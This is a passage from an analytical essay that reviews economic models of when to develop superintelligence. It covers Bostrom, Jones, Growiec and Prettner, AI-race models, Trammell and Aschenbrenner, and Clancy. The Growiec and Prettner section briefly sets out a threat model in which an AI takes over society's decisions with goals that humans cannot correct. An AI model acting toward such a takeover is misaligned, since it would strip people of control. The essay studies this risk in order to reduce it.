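Waiting 9.4 years is best for people now alive, and waiting about 38 years gives humanity the best chance of survival. Every delay in the table is far better for people now alive than never launching, which would leave them an expected 40 years. Waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would shorten their life expectancy by about a tenth and cut the remaining risk to humanity by more than half. In this example, the present generation could therefore achieve much of the risk reduction that the total view favors with a fairly small sacrifice, though the last few percentage points would require a larger one.

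Someone with a mixed view has to decide how much a possible person counts before choosing among the table's rows. Bostrom's 2013 estimate of 10^16 future lives comes to about 120 million years of life for each person now alive. If she gives possible people a ten-thousandth of the weight of living ones, the 38-year wait is still the best in the table. At a hundred-thousandth, she should choose 20 years. The interests of the living decide the matter only when the weight falls to about a millionth. So if the value for living people and the value for possible people simply add up, almost any concern for possible people leads to nearly the same timing as the total view.

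A person who finds the two views about equally plausible may not want to add them up. On the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where each ethical theory has influence in proportion to its plausibility and decisions are compromises among them. She could then give real weight to the deaths that delay causes, even though the possible future is so much larger, and might settle on a wait of about 20 years.

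She could also support research on ageing, since it has benefits on either view. If medicine cut the death rate to 0.5% a year without superintelligence, people now alive would do best to wait until the risk from launching superintelligence had fallen to about 4%, much closer to the level the total view implies. This compromise works only if the treatments arrive in time and reach most people, and Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

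## Jones: how much extinction risk growth could justify

In Bostrom's timing model, people tolerate a large risk mainly because a successful launch would give them very long lives. Faster progress would also make them richer, and economists have a standard way of weighing wealth against the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used this method to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify.

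### When to switch the technology off

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how long to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, but carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, and that if humanity survives, consumption per person stays constant forever after.

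Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk and *T* the number of years of use. Consumption rises from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). The planner chooses *T* to maximise e^(−*δT*)*u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming *c*. The best time to stop is when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*).

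Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In American estimates, a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for 40 years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

At first, another year of use brings an expected loss of 1% of six, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss in the first year would be 12% and the gain 10%, so the planner would never start.

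### Why extra wealth loses value

Each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Someone living on $1,000 a year can use another $1,000 to eat properly, while someone living on $100,000 may hardly notice it. How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls, which Jones represents by the number *γ*.

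When *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and well-being can rise without limit as people get richer. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the last. If we set average American consumption today at 1, Jones's formula becomes *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 for people twice as rich and 6.75 for people four times as rich. It never reaches 7, so no amount of wealth could make life even a sixth better than it is now.

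| *γ* | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

These figures are for an average American, and Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk. At *γ* = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average wouldn't run it at all. So well-off people have good reason to put survival before growth, but the billions of people who are poorer have less. Rich countries could help many of them without any risk of extinction by sharing existing wealth.

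### Why longer lives are different

Jones's second model includes the possibility that AI lowers the death rate. The planner now decides once whether to adopt an AI that carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case. The third row applies Jones's formula to a case he doesn't report, in which people live longer but consumption grows no faster than it would without the AI.

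| What a successful AI provides | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Half the death rate, ordinary growth | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Half the death rate, 10% growth | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The value of wealth depends heavily on *γ*, but the value of longer life hardly does, because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. In the baseline, the planner's discounting and the death rate together reduce the weight of future years by 2% a year, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 of them. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5%, which makes the stream worth about 67 years. The planner could therefore accept a 25% chance of losing all 67 and still expect 50.

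So people who already live well lose little by postponing greater wealth, but they may lose a lot by postponing longer life. They could also lose a lot by postponing other kinds of enhancement. The ceiling in Jones's formula limits how much money can improve a life, but a cure for depression or chronic pain could make life better at any income. A treatment that made every year a third better would justify about the same risk as the longer lives in the table.

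### Later or never

Jones's figures compare adopting the AI now with never adopting it, but under the survival-first ordering we would adopt it later. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until safety work has reduced the risk. Suppose, in his second model, that *γ* is 2, the AI would bring both 10% growth and half the death rate, and ten years of research would cut the risk to 5%. Waiting is then better if today's risk is above about 10%, even though at any risk up to 29% adopting the AI now is better than never adopting it. An online extension of his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, also considers pauses. Its author found an error in the code in 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

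Future generations enter the calculation only through the planner's discounting. Jones therefore tries a much lower discount rate in the case where AI brings infinite consumption and *γ* is 2. If the AI doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling on utility, so refusing the AI only delays their wealth, and Bostrom's 2003 argument applies.

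If the AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting has the opposite effect and raises the acceptable risk to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population larger in every later century, and lower discounting gives those future people more weight. But this result assumes that medicine would never improve without the AI. If doctors would halve the death rate anyway 50 years later, people could get longer lives by waiting, and the acceptable risk would be about 22%. With Jones's original discounting and 10% growth, the same assumption lowers the acceptable risk from 29% to about 20%.

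### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that somebody will develop advanced AI and asked how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. For comparison, he noted that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

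In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran ten million simulations with other values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

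These percentages look too high. Jones estimates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total more than 1.5 years' GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. He seems to compare the benefit with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years. With this corrected, his example justifies spending only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%.

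Many experts think the risk is higher than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. For anyone who accepts such estimates, his broader conclusion holds: heavy spending on safety can be worthwhile for people alive today, even if they don't care about later generations.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending against catastrophes. They object that democracies can't base their policy on one common argument from future generations, because it would require governments to reduce existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for the present generation. Cost-benefit analysis supports a milder version of the survival-first ordering, in which safety gets far more money than it does now but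 doesn't get everything.

### When extinction comes later

Jones assumes that an AI that doesn't kill everyone immediately never will. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drop this assumption. In their scenarios, an AI that can do all economically valuable work may take over society's main decisions. Its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start, or they may come to conflict with it later, when nobody can correct them. If the AI's arrival, its takeover, an initial conflict of goals and an inability to correct its goals each have a probability of one half, the probability of doom is 12.5% from an initial conflict and 6.25% from a later one, or about 19% in total.

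Growiec and Prettner then ask what a planner with a 3% discount rate would accept in return for 30% growth. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. When *γ* is 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years. Few people would accept either trade, and the planner does so only because a 3% discount rate gives so little weight to people living later.

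If extinction would come immediately or not at all, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% when *γ* is 1.5, and about one in 87,000 when *γ* is 2. (Growiec and Prettner's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner consider values of *γ* above 1 more realistic because most studies of individuals' attitudes to risk support such values.

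The last figure is far below Jones's 4.9%, partly because of how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive, which would mean someone could survive on about a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence would be almost at the ceiling and have practically nothing to gain from growth. If people consumed 100 times what they need, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.5%. That is still low enough to support caution, but it is more than 400 times as high as one in 87,000.

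Growiec and Prettner also doubt that anyone like their planner will make the decision. They expect it to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be unusually willing to take risks or may feel that competition leaves them no choice.

### Why companies might race anyway

Even cautious companies may take risks that a planner would refuse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they put more into speed and the risk of doom rises. With enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm will suffer in a catastrophe even if it stays out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

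In an invented example, three firms race for a prize worth 60 to the winner, each with an equal chance of winning. The race carries a 30% risk of a catastrophe that would cost every firm 100. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. A firm that withdraws lowers the risk only to 28%, so its expected payoff is −28. All three would be better off if nobody raced, but none gains by stopping alone.

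*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because it appears in every firm's payoff and cancels out. That is true only if one firm's withdrawal leaves the risk unchanged. A large enough catastrophe can deter a firm that believes withdrawing would lower the risk. If the catastrophe in the example cost each firm 1,000, a firm could expect −286 by racing and −280 by withdrawing, so it would withdraw.

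Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might shorten AI development. In his main scenario, three competing AI companies go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. The rule is based only on the companies' own gains and losses, so a planner who also counted everyone else's losses might want them to go slower still. Gan chose how strongly the companies respond to competition so that they would race at the assumed speed. His model therefore shows how much harm a race could do, but it is not evidence that real companies behave this way.

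Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think a company that convincingly commits to safer development can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model the rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. He expects little from the safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

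Limiting the companies' resources could also backfire. According to UChicago Harris, when there are only a few firms, more resources can make them safer because they can then pursue both speed and safety. The report also describes a possible government project that would put safety first and encourage private firms to be more careful.

In these models, every company might accept the argument for putting survival first and still race, because waiting is safe only if the others wait too. Putting survival first therefore requires an institution that can bind all of them, and Jones assumes a planner with that power.

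### If standing still isn't safe

Jones also assumes that a world without AI has no existential risk. Suppose it had a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful AI would end. With *γ* at 2 and no improvement in medicine, the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. Ending that small yearly risk therefore justifies about as much extra risk as all the added wealth does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think stagnation is dangerous, and they ask when faster progress would make humanity safer overall.

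## Trammell and Aschenbrenner: when faster progress lowers total risk

If all research stopped tomorrow, thousands of nuclear warheads would still exist and biologists would still know how to alter a virus. So nobody can stay safe just by refusing new technology, the way Jones's planner can. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start from a world that is already dangerous and ask how the speed of progress affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe.

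### How the argument changed

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone and published it as a working paper in 2020. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes his model as one in which inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. He summed up the lesson in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

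The 2024 version, written with Trammell, is more guarded. It treats technology itself as the source of danger and separately considers the risk from developing new technologies. Its main claim is that faster progress typically makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run.

In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) instead look for the growth rate that minimises risk, which they say is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. This claim is more careful because it allows that the safest rate could be positive but lower than today's. Gan cites a January 2026 version for its distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with progress.

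### Less time at each level

In the first model of the 2024 version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology has dangerous features, such as widespread skill at engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as vaccines. Humanity passes through all the levels in a fixed order, and only its speed can change. If cumulative risk is *X*, the chance of survival is e^(−*X*).

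Suppose one stage of technology carries a risk of 0.2% a year and humanity takes a century to cross it. The stage adds 0.2 to cumulative risk, so the chance of surviving it is 82%. If the crossing takes fifty years instead, the stage adds only 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. People make the same discoveries in the same order, but they live with the dangerous ones for half as long before moving on.

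To state this in general, let *A* be the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) the hazard rate at that level and *s*(*A*) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. Humanity spends a time d*A*/*s*(*A*) on each small step, so

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/*s*(*A*) d*A*.

Doubling the speed over any range of levels halves the risk from that range.

Faster progress can still make the next few decades more dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year for fifty years, 0.3% a year for the next fifty, and zero after that. If humanity skips the first twenty years, the dangerous second stage starts sooner, and the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years rises from about 5% to about 9%. But the chance that one ever happens falls from 18% to 16.5%. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that in this model, people who care about the near future may have a reason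 to slow technology down, while people who care only about long-term survival don't.

Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice in the model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever, making an eventual catastrophe certain. Going backwards wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to repeat the past century's nuclear stand-offs and dangerous biological discoveries.

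This assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. If it doesn't, a temporary burst of speed doesn't change whether humanity survives and may only bring the end closer. The model gives no reason to expect such a fall, and Thorstad makes the same objection to the time of perils hypothesis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that, on this model alone, people who sped up progress to reduce existential risk would be acting on "blind hope".

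### Why a richer society might become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason in their second model. They argue that existential risk could follow the same path as pollution, which economists have long suggested rises as a poor country industrialises and then falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar one for inequality.

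A planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous industrial process or paying for pandemic detection. Here *A* is what people could consume if they gave up nothing, and *x* is the share they actually consume. The hazard rate is

*δ* = *kA*^*α* *x*^*β*,

where *k* is a constant, *α* says how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and *β* says how much safety a sacrifice buys. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 2, doubling technology doubles the danger if people consume all they can. If they go on consuming only what they did before, *x* falls by half, and the danger falls by half too.

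The model therefore assumes that a society can make itself safer by putting all its new wealth into safety, without giving up anything it already has. This holds whenever *β* is greater than *α*. If *β* were no greater than *α*, people could survive in the long run only by letting their consumption shrink towards nothing.

At first, people are poor enough to need everything they can produce, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose. The planner then starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. This happens even if the planner doesn't care much about later generations. In the main simulation, the planner discounts the future by 2% a year.

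Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on *γ*, the number in Jones's model that measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if *γ* is greater than 1. Well-being then approaches a ceiling as people get richer, so consumption becomes less and less worth having compared with safety. In the long run the hazard rate falls each year by about

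*g*(*β* − *α*)(*γ* − 1)/(*β* + *γ* − 1),

where *g* is the growth rate of technology. If *γ* is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard rate levels off above zero.

When *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard rate approaches zero, but too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. It falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed, so the years from 1,000 to 2,000 carry as much risk as the years from 2,000 to 4,000. With the simulation's other values, humanity's chance of surviving to time *t* would eventually halve each time *t* doubled.

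In the simulation, *γ* is 1.5, a standard figure in macroeconomics, and growth is 2% a year. The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's risk at about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2050, then declines by about 0.4% of its level each year in the long run. Humanity's simulated chance of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65%.

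A sudden ten-year advance in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic, a gain of that size is worth roughly seven million years of delay if humanity's future is a billion years long. So on the total view, the extra safety would be worth far more than reaching the good future ten years earlier. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the simulation's values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% isn't a forecast.

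Expecting faster growth also leads the planner to sacrifice more for safety before anyone is richer, because there is a more valuable future to protect. Being richer also affects policy much as being more patient does. A permanent doubling of technology improves safety about as much as halving the planner's discount rate, so growth might achieve some of what philosophers hope to achieve by arguing that future people matter.

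### How much the planner gives up

In the simulation, a century after the planner starts trading consumption for safety, people are giving up at least 70% of what they could consume. Their consumption still grows, but in the long run by only 0.8% a year, while technology grows by 2%.

For comparison, Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending aimed partly at smaller disasters. They also note that 300 years ago nobody seems to have spent anything on preventing a man-made existential catastrophe. Spending has moved in the direction the model implies, but that is weak evidence that people will one day give up most of what they could have.

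The simulation is also wrong about the present, since it has no safety spending before about 2050. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "potentially unappealing" and say a small change to the hazard function would allow spending to begin while the risk was still rising, without affecting the long run.

A more serious weakness is that fast growth has to continue for a very long time. With the simulation's values, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, it would have to grow faster than time to the fifth power for humanity to have any chance of lasting survival. (The paper's formula for this threshold has *α* − *β* where it needs *β* − *α*.) Ord expects physical limits to hold the growth in value closer to the third power. If technology grew that slowly, the planner would keep increasing safety spending, but the hazard rate would fall too slowly to prevent an eventual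 catastrophe.

### Ten dangerous experiments

The danger considered so far comes from living with technologies that already exist. Suppose instead that it comes from experimenting with new ones, and that ten experiments lie ahead, each with a 1% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%, whether people run them in a decade or over a thousand years, so slowing down only postpones the danger. But stopping after five experiments would raise the chance of survival to about 95%.

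Haste could also make each experiment riskier, for instance because researchers have less time to learn from the last one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. When *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. When *ζ* is 2, going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles and the chance of surviving the ten experiments falls to 82%. When *ζ* is one half, going twice as fast raises that chance to 93%.

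Speed can be safer than this if the planner responds well. Faster experiments make a given year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety that year, and some kinds of spending protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are at work, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. With *β* at 2 and *γ* at 1.5, a brief acceleration then lowers risk as long as *ζ* is below 5 and the planner has already begun spending on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared protection.

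In reality humanity faces both kinds of risk. The paper's December 2025 version discusses this case in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business website. If the danger of experimenting rises more than proportionally with its pace, going too fast adds more risk than it removes. The safest growth rate is then finite, but it remains above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

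In an invented example, the earlier stage lasts a century at today's speed and carries a state risk of 0.2% a year. Crossing it also involves experiments that add 0.05 to cumulative risk at today's speed, and this amount rises in proportion to speed.

| Speed of progress | Risk from existing technology | Risk from experiments | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.4 | 0.025 | 65% |
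| Today's | 0.2 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Twice today's | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Four times today's | 0.05 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Eight times today's | 0.025 | 0.4 | 65% |

Here humanity should go twice as fast. But if existing technology carried a hundredth of that risk, 0.002% a year, the safest speed would be a fifth of today's, and the stage should take 500 years. The best growth rate is positive in both cases. The quoted passage therefore rules out stopping forever, but it doesn't support 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually makes a catastrophe more likely. People would have to measure both risks to know whether they are now going too fast.

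### When safety takes time

Faster progress is most dangerous when protection improves over time at a rate that technology can't increase. Trust between nuclear powers might work this way, if it comes from decades of keeping agreements.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which their result reverses and faster progress raises total risk. The hazard rate is *A* × *x*, where *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2) now represents policies and tools that improve steadily over time, whatever happens to technology. Technology follows the path *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*, so the hazard rate is (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2). If *k* is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*). If an acceleration raises *k* above 1, cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

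If *k* is one half, for example, cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of survival. If *k* is 1.5, humanity has no chance. If technology stood still, *k* would be 0 and the chance would be 37%, so stagnation is the safest course in this example. Waiting helps here because the protections keep improving.

Models of AI development often include this kind of protection. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), safety knowledge grows at a steady rate as long as developers devote a fixed share of their effort to it, and each year of safety research cuts the danger of every later system by about 64%. During a pause, the risk from advancing stops, and the risk from running existing systems shrinks as knowledge grows. In the main scenario, development without a pause has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. A year of safety research beforehand would lower that to about 39%, plus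 any risk that arose during the year.

In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause comes from the research done during it. Merely spreading the same advances over more months adds risk from existing systems and doesn't reduce the risk of advancing. So a government that halts development but does nothing with the time would be in roughly the position Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about.

### A mountain of risk ahead

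Most of the one-in-six existential risk that Ord estimates for this century comes from technologies that don't exist yet. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum thread about Aschenbrenner's draft, one reader asked why halting growth wouldn't therefore lower the risk. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* similarly argued that if risk is low now and humanity must pass through a period of higher risk (a "risk mountain") to reach safety, staying at the current level might be better than moving through that period faster.

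Whether halting technological progress is safer than continuing depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose existing technology carries an existential risk of 1% a century, while continuing carries Ord's risk of one in six, followed by complete safety. Continuing then gives an 83% chance of survival. Halting is safer for about the first 1,800 years, but the chance of surviving a halt of ten thousand years is only 37%. If existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, halting is safer for only about 180 years.

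Permanent stagnation is a bad plan on either figure, but a short pause could be worthwhile. At a risk of 1% a century, a ten-year pause would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it would be worth doing if it made the transition to more advanced technology safer by at least that much. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, a pause can't do this because the danger at each level of technology is fixed in advance. Their dispute with people who favour a pause is therefore largely about whether anyone would use the time to reduce that danger.

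### Rivals and bad planners

In the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thread, Carl Shulman objected that wealth may have little to do with the most dangerous decisions. Governments build weapons because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and rich governments can fear this too. The United States was one of the richest countries in history in the 1960s, when its nuclear stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads. Shulman thought governments could have both very low risk and high consumption if they solved such conflicts and understood the risks, but that more wealth wouldn't make them safe if they didn't.

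Wealth might even make rivalry worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of competing AI firms passes a critical level, giving each firm more resources increases the risk of catastrophe. Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) is a little more hopeful. In one of its models, the race eventually makes competitors rich enough to stop, though they often take more risk than they should before then. The paper is an unpublished draft, and this result covers races that raise consumption. An arms race reduces consumption, so its participants may never reach a point where they stop.

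Thorstad made a related objection to the 2020 version. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, he considered that version the best argument for a time of perils but doubted that consumption drives the worst risks. If new technology drives them, a society that consumes less isn't necessarily safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the 2024 model answers him, because it treats technology as dangerous in itself and lets the planner respond by restricting its use. This reply works only if the restrictions are effective, and one country's rules may not constrain a laboratory in another.

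Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's case for spending far more on safety, and accept that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster progress. But they think policy would have to fail severely and for a long time to do so. If governments are merely slow, and eventually spend as much on safety as their citizens' own interests justify, growth still makes them reach that level of spending sooner.

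This reply is reasonable for a risk that builds up over centuries. It is much weaker if the greatest danger comes in the next twenty years, because 2% annual growth makes people only about 50% richer in that time, and a catastrophe may come before governments learn to respond well, even if they would have learned by 2100. Faster growth would make people richer sooner, but it would also leave governments less time to learn.

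### Speeding up some things and slowing others

The case for speed applies to a "perfectly balanced" acceleration, in which everything that affects risk advances together. Real choices rarely speed everything up equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that favouring vaccines over dangerous biology may lower the risk of a pandemic more than any change in the overall speed of research. Their result is therefore compatible with Bostrom's differential technological development.

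Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that someone who wants only to reduce cumulative risk should prefer faster AI development if AI speeds up technology across the board, the hazard rate does not rise much more than proportionally with the speed of progress, and governments balance consumption against safety well. Even then, the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of it. They expect strict regulation to be one of the benefits of growth, since a richer society can better afford it.

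The commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* observes that most people worried about existential risk want society to spend a larger share of its resources on safety while growth continues, not to slow growth. Such spending could reduce the danger at every level of technology, whereas faster progress only shortens the time humanity spends at each level. In the first example, halving the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would raise the chance of surviving the century to 90%, the same as doubling the speed of progress. Doing both would raise it to 95%.

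The main lesson for the survival-first ordering is that waiting brings its own risks as well as lost flourishing. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on the same subject, presents the choice as one between the risks of progress and the risks of standing still, either of which could be larger in a given case. Someone who puts survival first might therefore hurry through a period when existing weapons are the main threat, then slow down before an experiment that people don't yet know how to run safely.

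None of this shows that radical enhancement in particular should come sooner. The models treat technology as a single quantity, and a cure for ageing wouldn't by itself shorten the time humanity lives with nuclear weapons. The prospect of a much longer life might make young people more careful, as the prospect of growth makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner more careful. But in Bostrom's timing model, the same prospect gives old people a reason to hurry.

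## Clancy: whether pausing science for a year would do more good than harm

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, took many of his numbers from patents, death rates and a forecasting tournament, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of theirs to make a curve easy to see. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which funds efforts to make research more productive, and he wanted to know whether such grants could do harm. His main worry is that faster progress in biology would let terrorists design unusually deadly viruses sooner.

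He compares the world as it is with one that does no science for a year. In the second world, people eventually become slightly poorer and die slightly younger than they otherwise would, but the period of dangerous biotechnology starts a year later.

### A parent's choice

Clancy begins with a simple case in which a child will be born just as the danger begins, and from then on everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. The child's parent can pause science for a year, which delays the danger by a year. If the child would otherwise have died in that year, the pause saves two lives, the child's and the grandchild's. If each life is worth *U*, the expected gain from pausing is 2*dU*.

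The pause also has a cost, which falls on the grandchild because science takes so long to help people. Let *x* be the share by which a year of science improves the grandchild's life through higher income, and *y* the share by which it does so through better health. The parent should let science continue if

2*dU* < (*x* + *y*)*U*, or *d* < (*x* + *y*)/2.

A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%, a gain Clancy values at 0.125% of a life. It also adds about 0.19 years to a life expectancy of 72.8 years, or 0.26%. Pausing science for a year would therefore do as much good as harm if the danger were about 0.2% a year.

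### What a year of science is worth

In the full model, technology raises income by 1% a year, and a pause in science cuts this to 0.75% for one year. About a quarter of patents cite scientific papers directly, and many more build on patents that do. But Clancy had to guess how much a pause would set back these inventions. He also assumes that science accounts for about 56% of the decline in mortality. The world's yearly death rate fell from about 10 per thousand people in 1985 to 7.5 in 2019.

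Discoveries take about 20 years to become technology in rich countries, and that technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person. A virus could spread worldwide in weeks, and Clancy dates the start of the danger to about 2038, almost sixty years before the average person benefits.

Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, perhaps because of AI or a nuclear war. A benefit 74 years away therefore counts for about 22% as much as the same benefit today. This makes a pause look better than it would if the yearly chance were lower, and he chose the figure partly to be cautious.

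### Two sets of forecasts

The estimates of danger come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. About 170 people took part, roughly half of them specialists in the risks and half superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting short-term events). They made forecasts, debated them and then revised them. The table gives the median forecasts that Clancy uses.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
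|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |

Clancy converts these forecasts into yearly risks for a world that AI hasn't transformed. On the superforecasters' figures, the dangerous period adds 0.0021% to each person's yearly risk of death, as if a year like 2021, the worst year of Covid-19, happened every 48 years. On the experts' figures, it adds 0.0385%, like having such a year every two and a half years. The yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 625,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 4,375 on the experts'.

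### Where the answer changes sign

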